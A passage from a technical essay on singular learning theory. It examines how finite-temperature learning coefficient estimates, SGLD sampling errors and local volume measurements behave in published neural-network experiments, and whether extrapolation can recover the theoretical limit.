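The paper is more relevant to Vaintrob's other argument, that exact singularities are unstable. In the drinks example, the small preference for tea in cups removes the singularity but has almost no effect on the estimate at t = 1. A singularity that is absent under the full data can still influence measurements at a finite temperature, provided that the dropped patterns are together too small to matter and t is large enough for the truncated estimate to be near its limit. In this example, only a narrow range of t meets both conditions. At t = 10 the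 truncated estimate is within 0.02 of its limit, but the full estimate has already begun to depart from it.

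## What happens in experiments when the scale is varied?

The calculations imply that an estimate changes when t does. Testing this on a network requires measuring again at a different n or β, and few experiments do so. Vaintrob varied the temperature on the zero function, and Chen and colleagues varied the sample size by a factor of 250. The other experiments below used one setting of the estimator or let it change with the problem. They are still relevant to scale because their estimates can be compared with a theoretical value.

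### Learning capacity against sample size

Chen and colleagues trained their image classifiers at 14 sample sizes N between 200 and 50,000. At each size they drew four resampled datasets, split each into five folds, trained five networks per fold and averaged the test loss of all 100 networks. They then fitted a smooth curve to these averages and computed the learning capacity from its slope.

At the largest sample size (50,000 images, or 2 million for the text dataset WikiText-2) they found:

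| Architecture | Data | Weights | Learning capacity | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST (digits, odd or even) | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.8% |
| LeNet | MNIST | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.5% |
| AllCNN | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 1.7% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 1.9% |
| RNN | WikiText-2 | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 0.04% |
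| LSTM | WikiText-2 | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 0.1% |

A regular model's capacity would be half its number of weights, so even the highest share is about 4% of the regular value. The data matter as much as the architecture. When Chen and colleagues concentrated the variance of synthetic inputs in fewer dimensions, the fully connected network's capacity fell from 1,117 to 70.

They report that most curves are flat at small and large N and rise sharply in between. The curves for AllCNN and the LSTM, however, do not flatten at large N.

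The flat part at small N may have little to do with the loss landscape. A constant capacity C lowers the test loss by C(1/N₁ − 1/N₂) between sample sizes N₁ and N₂, or by 0.0032C from 200 to 544 examples. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.30, so unless a learner starts out worse than guessing, its capacity over this range can't average more than about 730. This limit is the same for every architecture, which would also explain why different architectures had the same capacity at small N.

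The data barely constrain the flat part at large N, which would be more interesting because it could be the limit. A capacity of 5,805 implies that the Wide ResNet's loss falls by 0.029 between 40,000 and 50,000 examples, but the reported uncertainty in that loss is 0.02. For LeNet, the expected drop is 0.001 and the uncertainty is 0.01. These measurements are too noisy to distinguish a plateau from slow growth. If the loss approached its floor as N^(−1/2) instead of 1/N, for example, the capacity would keep growing as √N.

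Chen and colleagues compared the values with their count of large Hessian eigenvalues. The two measures had the same order of magnitude, and their rank correlation was 0.99 for the fully connected network and 0.2 for LeNet. The 0.99 is weak evidence of agreement, since any two curves that both rise with N have a rank correlation near 1.

Changing N moves the window of excess losses, which changes the scale examined around a solution. It also changes which solution training finds, because separate networks are trained at each sample size, so the curves mix the two effects.

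The sampling method also made a large difference. Chen and colleagues ran a version of the experiment that needed less compute, in which they used SGLD and added examples as the chain progressed. It covered 63 sample sizes. The capacities were much higher, and the plateau at large N disappeared on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues attribute this to jitter in the loss curve, which differentiation amplifies, and suspect that ordinary training also finds better weights than SGLD.

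### Two circuits in modular addition

A 2023 hackathon project varied the size of the problem instead. The team trained networks to add two numbers modulo a prime p, for primes up to 53, and averaged the learning coefficient estimate over five runs per prime. Networks that generalised had estimates close to 8p, while the team's theoretical value for a network with a single circuit was 4p.

A circuit is the part of the network that handles one frequency. It represents the two inputs as angles and adds them. Every network had learned at least four circuits. At p = 53 the number of circuits varied from four to seven, yet the estimates stayed within about 10% of each other. If each circuit had contributed separately to the estimate, the estimates should have ranged from 16p to 28p.

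The team suggested that the low-loss region consists of weights that implement at least two circuits. Suppose the loss stays low as long as any j circuits are intact. Then only j circuits have to stay close to their trained values, so by the rules for sums and products of losses, the coefficient is j times that of one circuit, however many circuits the network has.

The value of j depends on the tolerance. For example, let p = 53 and let each circuit of frequency k add 10 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/53) to the score of answer c. With one circuit, answers next to the correct one score almost as high, and the loss is 1.91. With two circuits, at frequencies 1 and 23, few wrong answers score well on both, and the loss is 0.11. At tolerances above 1.91, the network needs only one circuit, which gives 4p. At tolerances between 0.11 and 1.91, it needs two, which gives 8p. At smaller tolerances, it needs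 more.

The experiment may well have been in the middle range. If the team trained on 80% of all pairs and used β = 1/log n, then p = 53 gives n = 2,247 and t = 291, and an estimate of 8p = 424 corresponds to a mean excess loss of 1.46. But the amplitude of 10 is a guess, and a different value would move the boundaries of the range. Varying t on one trained network would be a better test. If the two-circuit account is right, the estimate should climb towards 12p and beyond as t rises, and fall towards 4p as t falls.

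The factor of two could have more mundane explanations. The write-up defines the coefficient through a volume that grows as ε^(d/2), which makes d twice λ. Doubling the estimate but not the prediction would produce exactly the observed discrepancy. An SGLD step size that is too large can also double an estimate. The theoretical value describes an idealised network, while a trained network has weights that do things the idealisation leaves out.

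The straight line in p is better evidence than the factor, but its points were measured at different scales. Under the same assumptions, t rises from 70 at p = 23 to 291 at p = 53. If the number of circuits that contribute had changed much over this range, the line should have bent.

For comparison, the team trained networks of the same design to memorise a random operation. The learning coefficient estimates for these networks grew roughly as p². Up to p = 25, they matched the number of training examples, 0.8p², up to a constant offset, as if memorising each example took one unit of complexity. For larger p, the networks no longer fitted the data well.

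This match is less persuasive than it looks. An estimate equal to n means that the mean excess loss is 1/β. At β = 1/log n and p = 25 that is 6.2, whereas guessing uniformly gives a loss of only 3.2. If the reported values are twice λ̂, the excess loss is 3.1, which is close to the loss from guessing. A sampler that destroyed everything the network had learned would return t log p, or about 0.41p² at p = 25, which also grows roughly as p². The mean sampled loss would settle whether the estimates describe what the network memorised or the sampler's destruction of it.

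### How an unfinished chain can look like a scale effect

SGLD starts at w* and spreads out from there, so a chain that stops too early gives an estimate that is too low. Let η be the step size and k the number of steps. In a quadratic direction with curvature h, for small steps, the contribution to the estimate after k steps is

½ · th/(th + γ) · (1 − e^(−ηk(th + γ)))

Without its last factor, this expression gives the value for a perfect sampler. That factor is close to 1 only if ηk(th + γ) is well above 1. In directions flat enough that this product is well below 1, the expression is about ½thηk, which is what a localising pull of strength 1/(ηk) would give. A short chain therefore reduces the contribution of flat directions to the estimate, as strong localisation does.

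Larger steps would help, but the sharpest directions limit their size. A finite step size η multiplies a direction's long-run contribution by 1/(1 − η(th + γ)/4). This factor is 2 when η(th + γ) = 2, and the chain diverges when η(th + γ) reaches 4.

Both errors depend on t, so they can imitate a scale effect or conceal one. Take the earlier loss with 10,000 directions, curvatures h_i = i^(−2) and γ = 1, and stop the chain after 10,000 steps:

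| t | Perfect sampler | Step size 1/t | Step size 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 78 | 66 | 0.6 |
| 10⁶ | 735 | 88 | 8.6 |
| 10⁸ | 3,927 | 88 | 88 |

Scaling the step size as 1/t keeps the sharpest direction equally stable at every temperature, but it also means that the same directions have time to spread at each one. The estimate settles at 88 and appears to have converged, although the limit is 5,000. With a fixed step size, the estimate rises as √t, the same power as the true growth, but its values are far too low.

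A plateau in a temperature sweep therefore doesn't by itself show that the limit is near. Running more steps at the same t would reveal the problem, because the correct value doesn't depend on the length of the chain. The variance of the loss would also reveal it. In the middle column at t = 10⁸, the learning capacity computed from many independent chains would be about 52, well below the estimate of 88. By the earlier test, the estimate should then be rising, but the sweep is flat.

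### Deep linear networks

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested samplers on deep linear networks, where the limit is known exactly. They varied the sampler and the step size but not the scale. The networks had up to about 100 million weights. They used a million examples and β = 1/log n, so t was about 72,400 throughout, and they set γ = 1. Each chain ran for 50,000 steps, and they averaged the loss over the last 5,000.

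Comparing an estimate with a known limit can reveal sampler error only if λ(t) is already close to that limit. To build the benchmark, Hitchcock and Hoogland start from layers made of zeros and ones, then multiply them by random matrices that stretch or shrink any direction by at most a factor of 1.65. With inputs of variance 1, this keeps every nonzero curvature at the minimum above about 0.035, while the threshold γ/t is 0.000014, so quadratic directions contribute almost fully to λ(t). Directions in which the loss is flatter than quadratic might still contribute less than they would in the limit.

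Each of the five samplers had zero average error at some step size, but a large share of the plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where its average error was zero. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, which adapt the step size to each weight, were accurate over a wider range. This fits the calculation above, since plain SGLD's single step size has to suit both the sharpest and the flattest directions.

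In a separate comparison on networks of up to about 10,000 weights, Hitchcock and Hoogland tested samplers at two kinds of minimum. At the most degenerate minima, plain SGLD gave estimates that were too low. At more typical minima, plain SGLD was accurate, but RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD gave estimates that were too high, and they could not explain why. The samplers shared the same n, β and γ, so they were all estimating the same λ(t). Differences between their estimates at the same minimum must therefore come from sampling, even if λ(t) is some way from the limit.

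The estimates often ranked networks correctly even when the step size was too small for accurate values, possibly because unfinished chains lowered all the estimates in a similar way. Steps that were too large raised the RMSPropSGLD estimates to orders of magnitude above half the parameter count. This failure is easy to notice because no learning coefficient can be that high.

The samplers' accuracy on these networks is an empirical finding, and no theorem guarantees that SGLD works on them. The loss of an N-layer network is a polynomial of degree 2N, and simple Langevin samplers can diverge when the gradient grows faster than linearly.

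Lau and colleagues had earlier reported accurate estimates for deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights, also at β = 1/log n. They compared each estimate with the learning coefficient of the whole model. As Hitchcock and Hoogland point out, that coefficient is a lower bound on the local coefficient at a randomly generated minimum, so an estimate that matches it may be too low. Errors of 10% or 20% are also hard to see on the main plot's logarithmic axes. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the estimates' order of magnitude than for their precise values.

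Deep linear networks are also an easy case because their learning coefficient is always half the number of independent directions that leave the set of minima, counted on the appropriate branch where branches meet. In other models the coefficient can be lower than this. For the model with mean w³ and true mean zero, half the count is 1/2, but λ is 1/6. Success on the benchmark doesn't show that a sampler can handle this stronger degeneracy, or that λ(t) would be near its limit if it did.

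Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated the coefficient of a single attention head during the training of a four-layer transformer. The true value is unknown, so they checked whether the estimates were consistent across four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, which can return plausible but wrong values without warning. The experiment tested sensitivity to the sampler and did not vary nβ.

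### Simple models that depart from theory

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, measured how the estimate grows with the difficulty of three problems. Every chain had γ = 1 and 2,000 steps. The paper's table of settings doesn't include the temperature, so the calculations below assume t ≈ 80, the value that β = 1/log n would give with 500 examples.

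The first problem was to fit 500 points with polynomials of degree 1 to 1,000. A polynomial of degree D has D + 1 coefficients and is a regular model, so λ = (D + 1)/2. The estimates were lower than this, and lower still when the inputs came from a narrower interval.

Two polynomials that agree on an interval of any width are identical, so restricting the interval can't create singularities in the way Lakkapragada suggests, by letting different coefficients give the same function there. With more than 500 coefficients, the 500 data points leave some directions exactly flat, but this doesn't explain low estimates at smaller degrees.

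Small curvatures explain why the estimates depend on the interval, as one would expect from a regular model measured at a small t. On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, the term x²⁰ never exceeds 0.000001, so its coefficient hardly affects the loss. For evenly spread inputs and noise of variance 1, the formula for a quadratic loss with localisation gives λ(t) ≈ 1.1 at every degree from 3 upwards. On the interval from −1 to 1, the curvatures for degree 1,000 add up to only 4.4 across 1,001 coefficients. However they are distributed, λ(t) can't exceed 131, while the limit is 500.5.

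The second problem used a linear network that maps 100 inputs to 100 outputs through a layer of width r. Matrices of rank r form a set of dimension r(200 − r), which gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². Lakkapragada's fit has the terms 87.342r − 0.429r², which put it about 12% below the theoretical value over most of the range. Lakkapragada treats this as a clean match, and the shapes agree. The shortfall could come from localisation, which would lower the estimate by 12% if a typical curvature were about 0.09. In that case, reducing γ from 1 to 0.1 and running a long enough chain would cut the shortfall to between 1% and 2%. If the shortfall persisted, sampler error would be the more likely cause.

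The third problem used autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. The data had 100 dimensions but lay in a subspace of dimension r, and the narrowest layer had width r. The estimates rose almost exactly linearly with r (R² = 0.998). Lakkapragada calls the result peculiar, because these networks are singular and there is no theoretical value to compare the estimates with.

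A simpler explanation may be that the sampling chain was too short for its step size. The step size was 0.00001, a hundred times smaller than in the other two problems, so ηk was only 0.02. The unfinished chain acted like a pull of strength 50, far stronger than the stated γ of 1. Directions with th well below 50 contribute about 0.01 × th each, so in those directions the estimate is proportional to the sum of the curvatures. That sum could easily grow linearly with r, because the number of weights grows linearly with r, as does the total variance of the data if the data's scale per dimension is fixed. Bringing the effect of the short chain down to the level of γ would take about 100,000 steps at this step size, 50 times as many as were used.

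## Is the exponent enough at a finite scale, or is the volume needed too?

An exact value of the exponent can still favour the wrong solution. Take two regions of equal loss, A and B, whose volumes for ε up to 1 are

V_A(ε) = 10⁻⁶ ε and V_B(ε) = ε²

The exponent is 1 for A and 2 for B at every tolerance. Their volumes are equal at ε = 10⁻⁶. A has the larger volume at smaller tolerances, as the limit predicts. B has the larger volume at larger tolerances despite its higher exponent, and at ε = 0.001 its volume is a thousand times that of A.

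The posterior behaves the same way. The integral Z(t) is 10⁻⁶/t for A and 2/t² for B, so with n examples and β = 1 the odds in favour of B are 2,000,000/n. B is 20 times as probable as A at n = 100,000, and A becomes more probable only when n exceeds two million. A perfect sampler would estimate the learning coefficient as 1 for A and 2 for B at every n, so comparing only those estimates would favour A even where B is more probable.

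### Why the theory discards the constant

If V = cε^λ, then log V = log c + λ log ε. As ε → 0, λ log ε grows without bound in magnitude while log c stays fixed, so any difference in λ eventually outweighs any difference in c. In the free energy expansion, log c is part of the bounded remainder.

Daniel Murfet pointed out in an earlier LessWrong discussion that a low λ does not mean a region takes up much of the prior, because the region's prior mass enters the free energy only at constant order. He reads λ as the number of additional bits it takes to get from a parameter with excess loss below 1/n to one with excess loss below 1/(n+1). This describes λ well, but a region's posterior weight depends on the total number of bits.

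Researchers studying particular networks often reason from the exponent. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), for example, treat grokking, in which a network abruptly goes from memorising to generalising after long training, as a phase transition between solutions with near-zero loss. They link a lower learning coefficient λ to a higher concentration of posterior mass. At a finite n and equal loss, this link holds only if the difference in λ, multiplied by log n, exceeds any opposing difference in log c.

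A LessWrong commenter, jacob_drori, asked why singular learning theory discards the overall scale of V, since it seems important. One reply was that only the dimension matters in the limit, and that the constant could matter in principle because real weights have finite precision, but it would have to be enormous. Another commenter answered that the constant is less important only by a factor of 1/log(data), which a realistic constant could overcome. It is also unclear which directions to count as flat if the curvatures follow a power law. A 300-dimensional sphere of minima with a larger radius might well beat a 301-dimensional one.

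A calculation supports the second commenter. Suppose one set of minima fills a 301-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and another fills a 300-dimensional cube. For the second set, the loss rises as ½u² in the remaining direction, so its coefficient is higher by 1/2. All other directions are the same for both. With 100,000 examples, the 300-dimensional set has more posterior weight if its sides are more than about 1.6% longer. With a billion examples, they must be about 3.2% longer. The constant does have to be large, but in 300 dimensions a small difference in side length produces a large constant.

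### Adding up the exponent over scales

The effective coefficient λ(ε) is the slope of log V against log ε, so integrating it recovers the volume:

log V(ε) = log V(ε₀) − ∫ λ(s) ds/s, for s from ε to ε₀

If ε₀ is the largest excess loss in the region, V(ε₀) is the region's whole prior mass. log V(ε) differs from log V(ε₀) by the area under the curve of λ(s) between ε and ε₀ on a logarithmic axis. The constant c therefore depends on the prior mass and on the exponent at all coarser tolerances.

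In the first example, region A had a small constant because its prior mass was only 10⁻⁶. A third region, C, can have the same constant with a prior mass of 1. Let its volume be ε⁴ for ε above 0.01 and 10⁻⁶ε below. At tolerances under 0.01 it has exactly the volume of A, but the loss of volume happened at coarser scales:

| ε | Exponent of C | Exponent of B | V_C | V_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 4 | 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
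| 10⁻³ | 1 | 2 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 2 | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 2 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 2 | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁴ |

Between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶, C has both the lower exponent and the lower volume, so an estimate made anywhere in that range would rank the two regions wrongly.

The same relation holds for the thermal coefficient, since λ(t) = −d log Z/d log t. Ignoring sampling noise, the free energy of a region at t = n is

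F = nL(w*) − log Z(0) + ∫ λ(s) ds/s, for s from 0 to n

where Z(0) is the region's prior mass. The integral converges at s = 0 because λ(s) is proportional to s there. A single estimate gives the height of this curve at one point, while posterior weight depends on the area under it.

### Is one value enough in practice?

Vaintrob acknowledges the integral in a footnote to *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it*. He adds that the estimate at a single cutoff of interest is enough for a rough figure for the free energy, and that this value tends to track generalisation.

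Multiplying a single value of λ(t) by log t, as the limiting law does with λ, can overestimate the free energy. If λ(t) grows as (log t)², as he conjectured for his example, the integral that gives the free energy is λ(t) log t / 3, so the product is three times too high at every t. With the ceiling on λ(t) from the zero-function calculation, the integral at t = 1,000,000 is about 22, and the product is 67. A factor of three may be acceptable in a rough estimate, but not in posterior odds, because an error of 45 in the free energy changes the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁹.

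A power-law spectrum does worse. For the quadratic loss with 10,000 curvatures i^(−2) and γ = 1, the exact area is ½ Σ log(1 + th_i/γ):

| t | λ(t) | Exact area | λ(t) log t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 78 | 153 | 717 | 4.7 |
| 10⁶ | 735 | 1,517 | 10,154 | 6.7 |

The shortcut ignores how small the coefficient was at coarser scales, and this matters more the faster λ(t) rises. One value per region can still rank several regions correctly if their λ(t) curves have the same shape and their prior masses are similar, but you can't tell from a single temperature whether the shapes match.

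Vaintrob's remark about generalisation is much better supported. The expected loss on a new example is a difference between two free energies, so the constant cancels. Apart from sampling noise, the difference is L(w*) + λ(t)/n with t = n. The exponent at the right scale is therefore enough for the prediction error within one region, but the volume affects which region the posterior favours.

However, the exponent has to be measured at the right scale. The prediction error is determined by λ(t) at t = n, but the usual β = 1/log n gives the coarser scale t = n/log n. If λ(t) grows as (log t)², an estimate made at this setting with 100,000 examples is 38% too low.

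### Behavioural loss and the effective parameter count

The choice of loss also determines what a volume or exponent measures. Bushnaq and colleagues raise three problems with using the ordinary learning coefficient to count the ways a network can implement one algorithm. Different functions can have the same average loss, a network that is still training is not at a minimum, and the limit ε → 0 distinguishes functions that differ only by noise.

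They address the first two with the behavioural loss,

L_B(w) = (1/n) Σ ‖f_w(x) − f_{w*}(x)‖²

where f_w(x) is the network's output on input x and the sum runs over the training inputs. They suggest replacing the squared distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for language models. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

As an example of the first problem, suppose a network outputs cos w and sin w, and the target for both is zero. The squared error is 1 for every w, so the ordinary coefficient is 0 even though the outputs change. The behavioural loss near w* = 0 is about w², so its coefficient is 1/2.

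The second problem disappears because L_B is zero at w* and never negative, wherever w* is. No nearby weights can have a lower behavioural loss, so an estimate at an unfinished checkpoint can't become negative, as it did for the tea-and-coffee example. A finite tolerance handles the third problem. The effective parameter count of Bushnaq and colleagues is twice the effective coefficient of this loss, λ_B(ε):

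N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε)

They conjecture that a representation of the network that removes all redundancy and captures its behaviour up to noise of size ε would need N_eff parameters. This can't be literally true for every network, because N_eff need not be a whole number. For example, if the output is w² and w* = 0, then L_B = w⁴ and N_eff is 1/2 at every tolerance.

The same network is also a counterexample to Bushnaq and colleagues' claim that the behavioural coefficient is always at least as high as the ordinary one. With the target set to −1, the squared error is (w² + 1)², and its excess over the minimum at w = 0 is 2w² + w⁴. The ordinary coefficient is 1/2 and the behavioural one is 1/4. Zero behavioural loss is a stricter requirement than equal training loss, as they argue, but the exponent also depends on how fast each loss rises away from zero. Their inequality holds if the excess training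 loss is at most a constant multiple of the behavioural loss near w*.

N_eff is twice a slope, so like λ(ε) it discards the constant. Two networks with the same effective parameter count at some ε can differ by any factor in the volume of weights that reproduce their behaviour.

### Measuring the volume directly

Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose estimate V(ε) itself in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. Their main cost function is a behavioural loss, the average KL divergence of the perturbed network's predictions from the original's. They call the result the local volume and usually weight it by the Gaussian distribution used to initialise the network. Without this weighting, the volume is often infinite because some weights have no effect on the outputs.

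The method picks a random direction u from w* and searches for the distance r(u) at which the cost reaches ε. It measures the region of points that a straight line from w* can reach before the cost exceeds ε. In d dimensions and without the Gaussian weighting, the region's volume is proportional to the average of r(u)^d over all directions.

This average is extremely hard to estimate by sampling. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with half of its axes of length 1 and half of length 100. A typical random direction meets the boundary at a distance of about 1.4, whereas a sphere of the same volume would have a radius of 10. Almost all of the volume lies in directions that random sampling never reaches, so the estimate from any feasible number of samples is about 850 orders of magnitude too low.

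To reduce the error, Scherlis and Belrose sample flatter directions more often and correct for this. For large networks, they find these directions using the running averages of squared gradients that Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps for each weight. The estimate is still effectively a lower bound, because the chance of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is at most 10^(−m), so they treat a larger estimate as more accurate. But the difference between two networks' lower bounds may not equal the difference between their volumes, so they also show the results of plain sampling when comparing networks.

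For Pythia-31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, one estimate of the probability of drawing a network from the initial distribution that is within a KL divergence of 0.01 of the trained one is one in 10^(360 million). This is about 39 bits per weight. Matching a weight to the full precision of a 32-bit number takes only about 25 bits if the weight has a typical size for the initial distribution. Either training moved many of the weights far into the tails of that distribution, or the estimate is far below the true volume.

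Scherlis and Belrose list five differences between their approach and the learning coefficient. They want V(ε) itself, not only its slope, and they want it over the full range of ε. They want to compare unrelated networks, including ones that generalise badly. They use cost functions other than the training loss, so they can study networks far from a minimum without a localising pull. Their method needs only a few samples, whereas SGLD needs a long chain.

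Lucius Bushnaq suggested in a LessWrong comment that the local volume describes the same region as his behavioural coefficient at a finite noise scale, and so should give a kind of upper bound on the ordinary coefficient at that scale. The method's developers replied that this seemed correct, and that measuring volumes at varying cutoffs was more or less equivalent to measuring the coefficient at varying ε. That equivalence holds for exact values, apart from one constant that the slopes leave out. The upper bound is doubtful, because the w² network violates it and, even when one region lies inside another, the smaller region can have the lower slope at a finite ε.

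The equivalence also fails for the estimates. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff, the slope for Pythia-31M was consistent with d/2, the value for a quadratic cost with no flat directions. They note that published learning coefficients are below d/2, and suggest that the KL cost or the Gaussian weighting explains the difference. The sampling method alone could also produce this slope. Suppose 900 of 1,000 directions are exactly flat and the other 100 are quadratic. The true exponent is 50. But nearly every random direction has a component along the quadratic ones, so r(u) grows as √ε and the estimated volume grows as ε^500. A slope of d/2 from this method is therefore not evidence against lower coefficients from SGLD.

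The local volume had mixed results as a complexity measure. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier to fit its training data but do badly on held-out images. As they had predicted, its volume was smaller than a normal classifier's at the end of training. But it was larger for much of training, and the order switched at around 30,000 steps, when the loss on the held-out images diverged sharply from the validation loss. In a follow-up on modular addition, EleutherAI, the group behind the method, found that networks with ReLU and GELU activations had similar volumes, though more of the GELU networks grokked. EleutherAI also tested whether small volumes reveal anomalous inputs. The method scored 0.38, where guessing gives 0.5 and the best method based on activations scored 0.76, and the group has no current plans to continue. These results count against the estimator as a practical tool,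 but they are weaker evidence about volume itself because nobody knows how far the estimates are from the true values.

SGLD could provide a check through thermodynamic integration, which Scherlis and Belrose propose. This means running chains at a series of temperatures and adding up the results, as in the integral for the free energy above. With a pull of strength γ toward w*, the integral can start at t = 0, where the samples come from a Gaussian around w* and Z is exactly (2π/γ)^(d/2). This value is the same for every network with the same architecture and γ, so it cancels in comparisons. The result is a volume weighted by distance from w*, and the prior probability of weights near w* has to be accounted for separately.

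However, the integral also accumulates the sampling errors in λ(t). If λ(t) is around 1,000 between t = 1 and t = 100,000, that part of the integral is about 11,500. A consistent 1% error in the estimates would shift the integral by about 115 and change the posterior odds by a factor of about 10⁵⁰, unless the same error affects both regions and cancels.

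## Can the limit be recovered by extrapolation?

An estimate at one temperature can't show how far it is from the limit, so several methods combine measurements at different temperatures. Most correct the reference loss that λ̂ subtracts, and only one is meant to correct for scale.

### Differences between temperatures

An error in the loss at w* goes straight into λ̂, multiplied by nβ. Watanabe avoids this reference loss by sampling at two inverse temperatures. Let G(β) be the mean of nL_n(w) over the tempered posterior at inverse temperature β. His estimator is

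λ̂_W = (G(β₁) − G(β₂)) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂)

For large n, G(β) is roughly nL_n(w*) + λ/β. The subtraction cancels nL_n(w*), and the division leaves λ.

The subtraction can also cancel an error from sampling noise. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Imai, 2019) shows that, on average, G(β) is lower than this approximation by the singular fluctuation, ν(β). The singular fluctuation is β/2 times the sum, over examples, of the posterior variance of each example's log-likelihood. A single-temperature estimate that uses the best parameter as reference is therefore too low by βν(β). In a regular model that can represent the true distribution, ν is d/2 at every temperature, so it cancels from λ̂_W. If ν varies with temperature, only part of it cancels.

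As β₂ approaches β₁, Watanabe's ratio becomes a derivative. This gives the variance estimator of Imai, which is the learning capacity computed with the sample loss:

λ̂_I = β² Var(nL_n)

Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its variance, so λ̂_I needs no reference loss either.

Watanabe's estimator λ̂_W is the average learning capacity between the two temperatures, because the learning capacity, t² Var(K), is the rate at which the mean excess loss changes with 1/t. The average is uniform in 1/t, so it gives most of the weight to the coarser scales. With temperatures at t = 1,000 and t = 100,000, nine tenths of the weight falls on t below about 9,200.

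Neither estimator removes the dependence on scale. Where λ(t) is still rising towards its limit, the learning capacity is below λ(t), so both estimators can be further from the limit than an ordinary estimate at the larger t.

Imai's tests on reduced-rank regression show a shortfall of this kind. These models are linear maps of limited rank, and their learning coefficients are known. Averaged over 100 simulated datasets, λ̂_I was within 1% of the exact value whenever the model had the same rank as the true map. In all ten cases where the model had a higher rank than the true map, the average was too low, by 0.08 to 0.35 on coefficients between 8 and 17. Simulating more datasets would reduce the random error but not the shortfall.

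### Which temperatures?

Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, object that there is no established criterion for choosing the two temperatures in λ̂_W, although the result is sensitive to them. Imai had already argued that no pair makes λ̂_W unbiased, and that β = 1/log n is the best choice for λ̂_I to leading order. But the argument for 1/log n equates the temperature at which the mean loss gives exactly λ with β*, the temperature at which the mean loss equals the free energy. These conditions are different. For example, with a purely quadratic loss and a flat prior, the variance gives d/2 at every temperature, so no single temperature is optimal.

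Takio and Suzuki propose replacing the second temperature with the empirical loss T_n, which is the average negative log-likelihood of the training examples under the Bayesian prediction. (This prediction averages the model's probabilities over the ordinary posterior, at β = 1.) Their estimator is

λ̂_T = (G(1/log n) − nT_n) / log n

It works because nT_n and nL_n(w*) differ by an amount that stays bounded as n grows, so their difference divided by log n goes to zero.

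They compared the estimators on a mixture of two Poisson distributions, fitted to 750 draws from a single Poisson distribution. The exact coefficient is 0.75.

| Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| λ̂_W, β = 1/log n and 1.5/log n | 0.777 | 0.230 |
| λ̂_W, β = 1/log n and 5/log n | 0.773 | 0.086 |
| λ̂_W, β = 1/log n and 1,000/log n | 0.808 | 0.085 |
| λ̂_I | 0.754 | 0.131 |
| λ̂_T | 0.758 | 0.066 |

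A wider gap between the temperatures makes λ̂_W less noisy, but a very wide gap makes it less accurate. λ̂_T has the smallest spread and is less sensitive to bad samples. In one faulty run on a different mixture, whose exact coefficient is 1.25, λ̂_I was 4.07 and λ̂_T was 1.59. Outliers affect λ̂_I more because a variance squares their distance from the mean.

However, λ̂_T doesn't extrapolate, and it avoids the choice of temperatures only by fixing them in advance. It is the ordinary estimator with T_n in place of L_n(w*). This improves the reference loss, but the estimate still reflects the scale t = n/log n, which is about 113 in this experiment.

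### Regression on 1/log(nβ)

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, describe a procedure that does extrapolate. It starts from the earlier correction for multiplicity:

λ̂ ≈ λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ)

This is linear in 1/log(nβ), so one can compute λ̂ at several values of nβ, fit a line against 1/log(nβ) and take the intercept, which corresponds to infinite nβ. The slope should be −(m − 1). Cullen and colleagues call the intercept a "bias-reduced estimate". Their grokking experiments use a single setting, nβ = 30, at which the correction is 0.29 for each unit of m − 1.

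For the regression to be valid, the logarithmic correction must be the only thing that still changes with nβ. Every temperature therefore has to be past the last crossover, and the pull γ has to be negligible. The pull lowers the contribution of a well-resolved quadratic direction by an amount proportional to 1/t, which is not logarithmic. At γ = 5 and nβ = 30, the values used in the grokking experiments, any quadratic direction with curvature below 0.17 contributes less than half of its limit. Sampling noise can add another trend, because the error βν(β) changes with β.

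Two of the solvable losses show what happens when these conditions hold and when they don't. For w₁²w₂² on the unit square, the thermal coefficient is

λ(t) = 1/2 − 1/(log t + 1.96)

apart from a negligible remainder. For c²w² + w⁴ it is

λ(t) = 1/4 + ½ t c² E[w²]

where the average is over the tempered posterior. The limit is 1/2 for both. The table uses five temperatures from t = 1,000 to t = 100,000, equally spaced in log t, with no noise, no pull and a perfect sampler. Watanabe's estimator uses the two end points, and Imai's uses t = 100,000.

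| Loss | λ(t) at 1,000 | λ(t) at 100,000 | λ̂_W | λ̂_I | Regression intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁²w₂² | 0.387 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.420 | 0.483 | −0.66 |
| c²w² + w⁴, c = 0.01 | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.261 | −0.07 |
| c²w² + w⁴, c = 0.1 | 0.297 | 0.454 | 0.296 | 0.424 | 0.675 | −2.71 |

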